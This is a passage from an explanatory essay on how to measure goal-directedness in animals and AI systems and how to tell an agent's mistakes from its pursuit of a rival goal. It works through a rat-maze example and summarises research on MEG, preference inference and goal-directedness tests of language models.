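The fourth row is the most relevant to mistakes. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the agent description was still almost 100,000 times as likely as the device description. The balloon was hard to reach, so a system that only reacted to nearby walls would have been unlikely to get there.

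In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned away to a different one. For an agent with a single fixed goal, this path would be a series of terrible mistakes, so the device description fitted better (64.5, against 92.1 for the agent description). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description fitted far better, at 30.3.

We can apply their formulas to the rat in the maze, assuming that food is the only possible goal and that each lamp comes on equally often. The best action is always to go to the lit arm, and the original rat does this in three trials out of four.

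| Trials observed | Probability that the original rat is an agent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 12 | 67% |
| 16 | 37% |
| 40 | 0.0003% |

The longer we watch the rat, the more it looks like a device. After four trials, its one wrong turn might be a random slip. After 40 trials, it has gone to arm 3 all ten times that arm 4 was lit, which is very unlikely if its errors are random but certain if it is a device that always goes to arm 3 when arm 4 is lit. The cured rat makes no such errors, so the probability that it is an agent is 98% after four trials and keeps rising.

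Watching the original rat for longer shouldn't change whether it is looking for food. The calculation leaves out the natural description of the rat, that it is after food but has trouble with one corner. Suppose we add agents that have a separate error rate for each lamp and always make the same error when they go wrong under a given lamp. Such an agent would produce the rat's 40 trials with a probability of about 1 in 44,000, compared with about 1 in 6.7 billion for a device. Whether the calculation favors an agent or a device therefore depends on which kinds of mistake we allow agents to make.

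### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with random behaviour rather than with a rival mechanism. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Agents with the same goal behave differently depending on how good they are at pursuing it, so to make predictions from a goal, MacDermott and colleagues construct a family of policies. For each achievable level of success, they take the policy that reaches this level on average and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy (hence the name). We therefore assume nothing about the policy except how competently it pursues the goal.

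When there is only one decision to make, these policies have a simple form. Let *s* be what the agent observes, *d* an action, and E[U | *d*, *s*] the average value of that action, given the observation, to an agent with the goal. The probability of the action is

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β E[U | *d*′, *s*]),

where the sum is over all available actions *d*′. The number β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β increases it chooses the best action more and more reliably. When β is negative, it prefers bad actions. Costly errors are always less likely than cheap ones when β is positive, unlike the errors in *Agents and Devices*, which are all equally likely.

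We then find the member of this family that best predicts the actual policy π, and compare its predictions with random guessing among the N available actions:

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/N)].

We average over the situations and actions that occur when the agent follows π. If the agent makes several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them. The value of an action then includes what the agent can expect from its later choices.

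For example, a mouse can go left or right, sees which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best member of the family also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. The units are *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

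MacDermott and colleagues prove several results about the measure:

- A score is never below zero, and a policy that chooses at random scores exactly zero.
- For a single decision, the highest possible score is ln N. An agent reaches it if its policy is the only best one for the goal.
- The score stays the same if we multiply all the values by a constant or add a constant to them. We don't have to decide whether cheese is worth 1 or 100.
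- The score is zero for any outcome that the agent's decisions cannot affect.

The last result holds because all policies are equally successful if nothing the agent does affects the outcome. The most random policy with that level of success is to choose entirely at random, so the family contains only that policy, which predicts no better than random guessing.

A policy that is uniquely bad for the goal, worse than every other policy, also gets the highest score. For example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, but mention that we could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

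### The rat's score

In the maze, the rat observes only which lamp is on and chooses among four arms, so the highest possible score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose its goal is food, with a value of 1 if it eats and 0 if it doesn't. When arm 2 is lit, arm 2 has an expected value of 0.9, arm 1 has 0.1, and the other two have 0. The pattern is the same for the other lamps.

The best prediction of the original rat comes from β ≈ 2.66. An agent with this β goes to the lit arm with a probability of 77%, to the arm before it with 9%, and to each of the others with 7%. When arm 1, 2 or 3 is lit, the rat goes there, and we gain ln(0.77/0.25), or 1.12, over random guessing. When arm 4 is lit, the rat goes to arm 3, and we lose 1.00 because we gave this a probability of only 9%. The average is

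0.75 × 1.12 − 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.59.

If the goal is to reach the lit arm, the best prediction is that the rat goes there 75% of the time and to each of the other arms about 8% of the time, which gives a score of 0.55.

| Rat | Finds food | Score for food | Score for the lit arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Cured of the wrong turn | 90% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Chooses an arm at random | 25% | 0 | 0 |
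| Runs to arm 3 every time, in the second maze | 70% | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The cured rat has the highest possible score for food, although a misleading lamp makes it miss the food in 10% of trials. These misses don't lower its score, because the policies we compare it with also have only the lamp to guide them, and none can do better than always following it. The wrong turn lowers the original rat's score by 0.80, because the rat could have gone to the lit arm, as a good food-seeker would have.

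The original rat scores slightly higher for food than for the lit arm because its wrong turn leads to arm 3. When arm 4 is lit, arm 3 has food in 10% of the trials, so it is a slightly better choice than arm 1 or arm 2 for an agent that wants food. For an agent that wants only to reach the lit arm, all three are equally bad. The difference of 0.04 gives little reason to choose one goal over the other.

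We can also read the score as evidence. At 0.59 per trial, ten typical trials multiply the odds that the rat is a noisy food-seeker rather than a random chooser by about 370. The wrong turns slow the growth of the evidence but don't reverse it. A rare mistake has even less effect. If arm 4 were lit in only 1% of trials, the rat's score for the lit arm would be 1.32, close to the maximum. Under the strict condition, the same rare mistake would mean that the rat didn't have this goal at all.

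For a given maze, the score for food depends on the rat's behaviour only through how often it finds food, because ln π_β is β times the expected value of the chosen arm, minus a quantity that depends only on the lamp. A rat that slipped at random and found food in 70% of trials would therefore also score 0.59. This avoids the odd result that the original rat looks less like an agent the longer we watch it. But it also means the measure cannot distinguish a rat with one bad corner from a generally clumsy one.

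The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. The rigid rat ignores the lamps and runs to arm 3, where the food usually is in its maze. Its score for food nearly matches the original rat's because the measure compares a rat with a random chooser rather than with the best fixed habit.

### Which counterfactuals count?

MEG depends on counterfactuals about what the rat would do under each lamp and about what would have happened if it had entered a different arm. Both kinds concern the maze as it is, and MEG weights each lamp by how often it comes on.

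Unlike the test in *Discovering Agents*, the score doesn't depend on what the rat would do if its actions had different effects. Two cured rats would both score 1.39 for food today even if one would soon adapt to rewired lamps and the other would keep running to the lit arm for the rest of its life.

If the experimenter rewires the lamps so that they mislead in 90% of trials, the score of the rat that doesn't adapt falls to 0.10. The best-fitting β is then negative, so the rat counts as very slightly inclined to avoid food, although its behaviour hasn't changed. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that changes in the environment can have this effect. They suggest that recomputing the score in altered environments, as Kenton and colleagues' approach would recommend, might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour, but they leave this for future work.

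MEG has two advantages over looking for changes in policy. We don't have to decide in advance which variables are "mechanisms", and a mouse that adapts badly gets a low score instead of violating a proof's assumptions. But MEG is worse at distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect one outcome only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome, provided that we consider every possible way of valuing each. The mouse on the ice affects whether it gets cheese only through where it ends up, so it scores at least as high for its position as for cheese, even if it cares only about cheese.

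### Goals we don't know in advance

So far we have chosen a goal and asked how well it predicts behaviour. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every goal in some class and take the highest. For example, we might suspect that a program that recommends videos is influencing what its users like, without knowing in which direction. We would then find which of all the ways of valuing users' preferences best predicts its recommendations.

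The class of possible goals must not be too broad. If goals can concern the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the highest score. The original rat would score perfectly on the goal of "entering the lit arm, or arm 3 if arm 4 is lit", and its wrong turn would no longer be a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing outcomes that don't include the actions. If the only outcome is whether the rat eats, there are effectively three goals (to eat, to avoid eating, and to be indifferent), and the rat's score is still 0.59.

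They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these corners. In 30% of moves, wind also blows the agent one square up. The agent gains 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

One experiment introduced random errors into a good policy and scored its goal-directedness with respect to the actual reward. The policy scored 2.4 with an error rate of 10%, 0.20 with 50%, and about 0.01 with 90%. These scores are lower than one might expect, since a policy without errors scored 37.8 in another experiment. Random errors probably lower the score this much because they are as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. The policies in the comparison family make errors less often when the errors would lose more reward, so a policy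 that sometimes steps off a cliff resembles only the least rational of them.

MacDermott and colleagues searched for the reward that best fitted the policy with 10% errors and found one for which the policy scored 26.1. The best-fitting goal was therefore not the one the policy came from, and the mistakes seem to be a large part of the reason.

Their other experiment used policies without errors but made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four.

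| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed at it. But an agent that can use any of four goal squares still goes to the nearest ones, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better. In the first row, the best reward found by the search scores lower than the actual reward. The search adjusts a neural network step by step and may miss the best reward, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

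Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid naming a goal altogether. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a *reward* at random and then find a policy that is nearly the best for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under these methods:

G(π) = P(π | chosen for a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

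To estimate the ratio, they generate equal numbers of policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from a reward, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Because a policy need only be *nearly* the best for some reward, it can make occasional errors and still have a high ratio.

Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that did so less often, and that could reach more states, tended to get higher ratings. This is plausible because an agent trying to get somewhere usually keeps moving, but it would count against the cat at the mousehole, which stays still in order to catch a mouse.

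Xu and Rivera also applied a version of the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Some copies learned from one random word fragment in each training text, and others from every fragment. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two kinds, even when the classifier had been trained on a different set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera compare learning from a single fragment to pursuing a reward that is available in only a few states. The comparison is loose, and the classifier may have detected only traces of how each copy was trained. A related post, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, warns that such classifiers can overfit to biases in the training process.

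### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections concern unreachable goals. They imagine a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy, including wandering at random, is then an equally good way of pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed at anything it can't influence.

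The zero-influence result seems to resolve this. If there is no cheese, nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so its score for cheese is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid. They think the result shows only that all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese, not that none is.

I don't think this reply succeeds. A score of zero means that the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than random guessing, whether or not a higher score was possible. The measure therefore doesn't attribute a desire for cheese to every mouse in an empty grid. In fact, the example shows that it can't attribute one to any of them. A mouse that searches every corner scores the same as a mouse that sleeps, just as the amateur geometer scores zero for squaring the circle however hard he works. MacDermott and colleagues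 allow for this when they say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

We can recover some of the evidence by including other circumstances. If the grid sometimes contains cheese and the mouse can't tell in advance when, searching is useful on average and can earn a positive score. This doesn't help with the geometer, whose goal is impossible in all circumstances.

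Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples of this kind can be answered similarly. A stone that "craves" cheese can't move, so it has only one option and its highest possible score is ln 1, which is zero. A mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes also scores zero for reaching it. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about this case, since the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same value. But if the values are the same, all policies are equally successful, and the argument behind the zero-influence result still applies.

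Their worry about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. The CliffWorld results support this worry. When a policy was designed to reach any of four squares, the measure gave a much higher score to a narrower goal than to the intended one.

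They also object that MEG treats everything except the agent as a fixed environment. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese and each can see where the other goes. If one walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. We could hold one mouse's policy fixed and calculate a score for the other, but this ignores how each would respond if the other changed its strategy. Methods from game theory can include these responses, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

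Looking inside a system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. However, Xu and Rivera's classifier for language models used internal activity, not raw weights, so the experiment isn't a direct test of their method.

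Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Someone who accepts Dennett's view could agree with much of this. MEG depends on which outcomes, actions and observations we include, but once we have chosen them, every correct calculation gives the same number. The original rat is more predictable as a food-seeker than a random chooser is, whether or not that is all there is to having a goal.

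### Lack of skill and lack of direction

A low score can have different causes. The original rat might be unable to find its way into arm 4, or it might be able to but not bother. Its MEG is 0.59 in both cases, because MEG depends on what the rat achieves, not on what it could achieve.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and abilities for a given goal. If R is the agent's average performance, R₀ is that of an agent that acts at random, and R* is the best that an agent with the same abilities could achieve, then

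GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. The score resembles the failure-rate bound, except that we compare the agent with the best possible agent with the same abilities, so an agent can have a perfect score on a task it often fails.

For the rat, R is 0.70 and R₀ is 0.25. To find R*, we have to test separately whether the rat can get into arm 4.

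- If it can, the best it could do by following the lamps is 0.90, so GD = 0.45/0.65, or 0.69.
- If it always ends up in arm 3 when it tries to reach arm 4, the best it could do is 0.70, so GD = 0.45/0.45, or 1.

The rat behaves the same way in both cases. In the second, it is as directed at food as it could be, and the wrong turn reflects only a lack of skill. But the formula is undefined when a goal is out of reach, because R* and R₀ are then equal and the denominator is zero.

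Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models that stacked simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm for a single measurement and 0.3 cm for the average of nine. A model directed at this goal would therefore measure the promising blocks many times.

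To find out what a model could do, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and stacked them. The average height of its towers was R*. Other tasks required a model to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In some cases, the program randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and interrupted it with irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

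Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so, and its towers were worse than they needed to be.

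The scores did not simply reflect skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, but were no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their goal-directedness on that task was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't complete the task perfectly either, but they used nearly all their ability. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks. The ranking was also similar, with some exceptions, when Everitt and colleagues looked at how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling.

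Everitt and colleagues considered whether text length could explain the shortfall, since models often do worse with long texts and the larger tasks involved longer ones. But when the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" also improved its performance, though not to the level that its abilities allowed.

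The method depends on the separate tests measuring a model's full ability. If a model is also careless in those tests, R* will be too low and its goal-directedness will seem too high. The method can also mistake a lack of skill for a lack of direction. For example, if we tested only whether the models in Li and colleagues' experiments knew the facts, we would attribute their wrong actions to a lack of direction, when they may have been unable to combine those facts. Everitt and colleagues checked for this by reading the models' reasoning. The models nearly always had the right general plan, although in several tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

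A model that scores low on the given goal may still be strongly directed at another goal. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be doing what that training encouraged. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals, which weigh any goal against saving energy. The results come from only one kind of environment and from models available in early 2025, so they may not hold for later models.

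A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), starts from the same worry that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. After testing an agent's abilities, the researchers changed its environment without making the task easier or harder, and its performance stayed about the same. But it did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also tested whether they could recover information about the goal from the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned.

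## How can a mistake be told from the pursuit of another goal?

If a test of goal-directedness allows for mistakes, almost anything an agent does could be a failed attempt at almost any goal. A *rival goal* is another goal that would explain the same behaviour, often with fewer mistakes.

If we judge only by success rate, two other goals fit the original rat better than finding food. The rat finds the food in 70% of trials, but it ends up in the lit arm in 75% and stays out of arm 4 in all of them.

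It is even harder to tell which goal an agent is pursuing when it never succeeds. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses what Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals. In his example, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole may be waiting for a mouse, but its behavior fits waiting for a bird just as well. One possible test is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out or a bird had landed nearby. Tugby thinks it is difficult to turn this test into a definition that is neither circular nor trivial and has no counterexamples. The test may also fail to identify the cat's goal, since a hungry cat would probably pounce on either animal. Our main reason for thinking it is waiting for a mouse is that it chose to wait at a mousehole.

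### Paul's car battery

Löhrer retells an example from Sehon's 2005 book. Paul fits a new battery in his car and connects it in a way that burns out the cables. Did he make a mistake, or was he trying to ruin the cables?

Sehon requires that we make the best rational sense of an agent, which is a version of the *principle of charity*. This seems to favour reading Paul's action as sabotage. His wiring was a much better way to burn out the cables than to get the car running, so if we applied the principle pedantically to this one action, we would have to call him a saboteur.

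Sehon's preference for simple theories corrects this. Suppose Paul paid for the battery himself, needs the car for work tomorrow, and swears when he sees the smoke. To explain this as sabotage, we would need a secret motive and a reason for the swearing, whereas a single mistake about the terminals explains all of it. It can be better to treat someone as less than fully rational on one occasion if the alternative makes them seem even less rational overall.

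This seems the right way to judge Paul, but it works because we know so much else about him. If he were a trained mechanic who had just insured the car for twice its value, the same wiring would look like sabotage.

The two explanations differ in what Paul would have done if he had known what his wiring would do. He would have swapped the cables if he wanted to drive the car, and left them as they were if he wanted to ruin the cables. A counterfactual like this is useful when it rules out the supposed mistake, because then only the goal is left to explain what he does.

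We can also extend Sehon's method to some animals. According to Stoutland, Sehon counts cats as agents but not wasps, because cats' behaviour is rich enough and we can understand how eating or going outside would be of value to a cat. If rats are more like cats in this respect, we can reject some rival goals because they would be of no value to a rat. The original rat would have made no mistakes if its goal were "Reach the lit arm, unless it is arm 4, and in that case reach arm 3", but it is hard to see why a rat would value that. Staying out of arm 4 is harder to reject as a goal, because the arm might smell of cats and a rat would have reason to avoid it.

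### Separating what an agent wants from how it goes wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem remains even if we know everything about an agent's behaviour. They describe an agent with two parts. Its *reward function* R represents what it wants, by giving each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. Its *planner* p represents how it gets from what it wants to what it does, including all its biases and blunders. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, so

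p(R) = π.

An observer who wants to know the agent's goal sees only π and has to work out both p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Even so, any reward function fits, because a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives gives p(R) = π for every R.

That planner is absurd, since it implies that the agent would behave in the same way whatever it wanted. We might hope to exclude such explanations by preferring simple ones, as Occam's razor tells us to. But some absurd explanations are very simple. For example, all of these fit the original rat:

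| Explanation | What the rat wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | food | follows the lamp, but takes a wrong turn on the way to arm 4 |
| Reversed | to avoid food | does whatever it would do, under the ordinary explanation, if it wanted food |
| Flawless | to do exactly what it does | always picks the best action |
| Perverse | not to do exactly what it does | always picks the worst action |
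| Indifferent | nothing | would do the same whatever it wanted |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Every planner and reward function that fit the agent together contain its policy, because we can get the policy by applying one to the other. This takes only a short program, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
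2. Once we have the policy, a short program can turn it into the flawless, perverse or indifferent explanation. These three are therefore about as simple as any explanation could be.
3. We can turn any explanation into its reverse by adding two minus signs. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the reversed pair fits the behaviour exactly as well as the original pair.

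Listing the rat's policy, for example, takes 8 bits, because we have to name one of four arms for each of four lamps. The ordinary explanation has to produce the same list, but it also includes food, how the lamps relate to the food, and a fault in one corridor.

The third step shows only that an explanation and its reverse have comparable complexity, not equal complexity. If each extra bit makes an explanation half as likely, ten extra bits for the minus signs would make the reverse about 1,000 times less likely. But the number of bits needed for the signs depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reversed explanation is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume that the language is reasonable, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

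Even if simplicity counts against the reversed explanation, it may favour the flawless or the indifferent one over the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this for humans but call it a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person's biases needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's goals must also decide which of these patterns are errors. People from different cultures disagree about that, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. None of this information is in the policy, so including it makes the ordinary explanation longer.

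Even if the explanations all predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is true when we want to help the agent. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, compares them to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change how likely one is relative to the other, and we can use either to make predictions. But a helper who believes the ordinary explanation will put more food in the maze, and one who believes the reversed explanation will take the food away. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how badly this can go. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the helper can't rule that one out.

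### Assumptions about which errors are likely

Several people suggested other measures of simplicity to Armstrong and Mindermann. One suggestion was to count a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent explanation takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Another was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the flawless, perverse and indifferent explanations, but not a mixture that uses the flawless explanation in half of all situations and the indifferent one in the rest. It also doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, because a minus sign adds about as much complexity to the planner as to the reward function.

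A more promising reply is to assume something about how agents make mistakes. The most common assumption is that errors are random, and that they are rarer the more they set back the agent's goal. This rules out the reversed explanation of the rat, since a rat that wanted to avoid food would very rarely do so well at finding it. But people, like the rat, often repeat the same mistake, and an observer who expects random errors will eventually conclude that they wanted the result.

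Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they argue that we can't learn them from observation alone. To see why we need them, consider how likely a policy is given a goal:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum is over all the planners that the agent might have. We can't calculate this without P(p), the probability of each way of going wrong.

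The rat example shows how much can depend on P(p). Suppose rats that want food normally follow the lamp, but a proportion *q* of them have one fixed fault, so that under one lamp they always end up in the same wrong arm. There are 12 possible faults (three wrong arms for each of four lamps), which we assume are equally likely. The probability that a food-seeking rat has our rat's policy is then *q*/12. Now consider rats that want only to stay out of arm 4 and settle at random on one of the other three arms for each lamp. They have 3⁴ = 81 possible policies, so the probability that such a rat has our rat's policy is 1/81.

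| Food-seeking rats with a fault | Probability of the policy if the rat wants food | Which goal the behaviour favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/1,200 | staying out of arm 4, by about 15 to 1 |
| 15% | about 1/80 | neither |
| 50% | 1/24 | food, by about 3.4 to 1 |

Watching our rat for longer wouldn't change these odds, because it does the same thing under each lamp every time. We would need other evidence of how often rats confuse corridors. The calculation also doesn't distinguish a rat that wants food from one that wants to reach the light. If both kinds of rat have the same faults equally often, our rat's policy is equally likely under either goal.

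People make judgements like this about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this shows that people share normative assumptions, so they don't regard it as a counterexample. That seems plausible, and it makes the result less worrying than it first seems. We can assume without proof that Paul isn't a man who loves burnt cables and always acts against his own wishes, but we should admit that nothing he did rules out that possibility.

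Another reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, which loses only in the very unlikely case that Bob holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but either could explain her decision.

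Suppose that Alice is following a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is *below* 50%. If we could read the program, we would know which goal she had, provided we were sure that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Working out what the variables represent is a large part of the problem with a human brain, where nobody has labelled them.

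Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote that in practice we could also watch Alice in other circumstances, such as when she knows what Bob is holding. This is the same method as telling Paul what his wiring would do. If Alice sees that Bob has a weak hand and still calls, she wants the money. They add that drawing this conclusion already requires many normative assumptions. One example is that knowing Bob's cards makes her better at getting what she wants.

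### When the lamp always misleads

We can't tell the rat where the food is, but we can change the maze so that a rat seeking food and a rat seeking light should behave differently. In the original maze, both should run to the lit arm every time. Suppose the experimenter rewires the lamps so that the food is always in the arm before the lit one. Suppose also that the rat has plenty of time to learn this, but still takes its wrong turn whenever it heads for arm 4.

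| Original rat | Finds food | Ends up in the lit arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewiring | 70% | 75% |
| After the rewiring, if it wants food and has learned | 75% | 0% |
| After the rewiring, if it wants to reach the light | 25% | 75% |

Once a rat learns that the lamp misleads, it will stop following it if it wants food, but keep following it if it wants light. The two rats still behave differently even though the wrong turn affects both. The food-seeker now goes hungry only when arm 1 is lit. The light-seeker eats only when arm 4 is lit, because its wrong turn happens to take it to the food.

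Occasional slips wouldn't hide the difference either. Suppose a rat with either goal slips in 5% of the trials in which arm 1, 2 or 3 is lit. Each of those trials in which the rat avoids the lit arm then multiplies the odds that it wants food by at least 19. In the original maze, the maximum entropy scores for the two goals were so close that ten trials would change the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

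The test still assumes that when an agent learns more about its situation, it tends to get better at achieving what it wants. Without this assumption, we couldn't rule out that the rat wants to avoid food but always does what a food-seeker would do. Such a rat would also stop following the lamp, and no other behaviour could distinguish it from a rat that wants food. The assumption is much weaker than the strict condition, since the agent can still make any number of mistakes, as long as learning doesn't usually make things worse.

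If the rat keeps running to the lit arm, there are at least three possible reasons:

- It wants to reach the light.
- It wants food, but it can't learn that the lamp now misleads.
- It runs to lit arms out of habit, and this has nothing to do with what it wants now.

Further experiments could help. We could test whether the rat can learn a similar reversal when a sound signals water. If it can, the second reason becomes less likely. We could also put food in plain sight at the end of an unlit arm, so that the rat doesn't have to learn anything about the lamps. If it runs past the lamp to the food, it was probably following the lamp to get food all along, though a sceptic could say that it likes both and likes food more. We could also watch whether the rat sniffs around the empty food cup in the lit arm, as if it expected to eat.

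But suppose the rat can't learn anything new, can't detect food until it is eating, and does nothing in the maze except run. A rat seeking food, a rat seeking light and a rat acting out of habit would then do the same thing in every circumstance we could arrange, so we couldn't use counterfactuals about its behaviour to tell which one it is. They could still differ, just as Alice could have been running either program when she called. To find the difference, we would have to look at how the rat works or how it came to run to lit arms.

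### A key that opens nothing

Researchers can change a language model's task and also examine its internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by asking it to move one square at a time through a grid to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, written out as text, so its errors couldn't come from missing information. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, with six densities of walls. The researchers made ten grids of each kind, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

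In some further grids, the researchers added a key that could serve as a rival goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model had to fetch the key first, and it reached the goal every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

A random step will often bring the model closer to the key, so the 75% is weaker evidence than it seems that the model also wanted the key. The instructions also explained what keys and doors were, so the model may have collected the key because it wrongly expected to need it. If so, its detours were mistakes in pursuing the original goal. One could test this by telling the model that the key opens nothing. If it stopped making detours, it had probably misjudged what the key was for, and if it continued,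 the key would look more like a second goal.

In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Taking that path wasn't a mistake, since the other was no shorter. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 pairs of runs, a gap of four points could easily be chance.

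The researchers also trained *probes*, small programs that predict something, such as the goal's location, from a model's internal activity. They found that the model had a coarse map of the grid, including its own approximate position and the goal's, and that its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some of its failures may therefore be misperceptions. If the model represents the goal as one square to the left of the goal's actual position and walks to that square, it is still pursuing the same goal but is mistaken about where it is.

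The map supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. An agent that wanted to *avoid* the goal square would also have to represent the square's location, so the map doesn't rule out the reversed explanation either. After the model had reasoned about its move, its internal activity contained less information about the layout of the grid and more about the next step. The same failure might therefore look like a misperception or a miscalculation, depending on when the researchers examined the model.

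### Pedestrians who think a café is closed

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, try to infer what an agent wants separately from what it believes. They simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 places to visit, four in each of six categories. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and a list of the places it believed to be open. Every place was open, so a pedestrian's only false beliefs were that certain places were closed. For each trip, the simulation picked a category, then a place in that category that the pedestrian believed to be open. The pedestrian walked there by a nearly shortest route.

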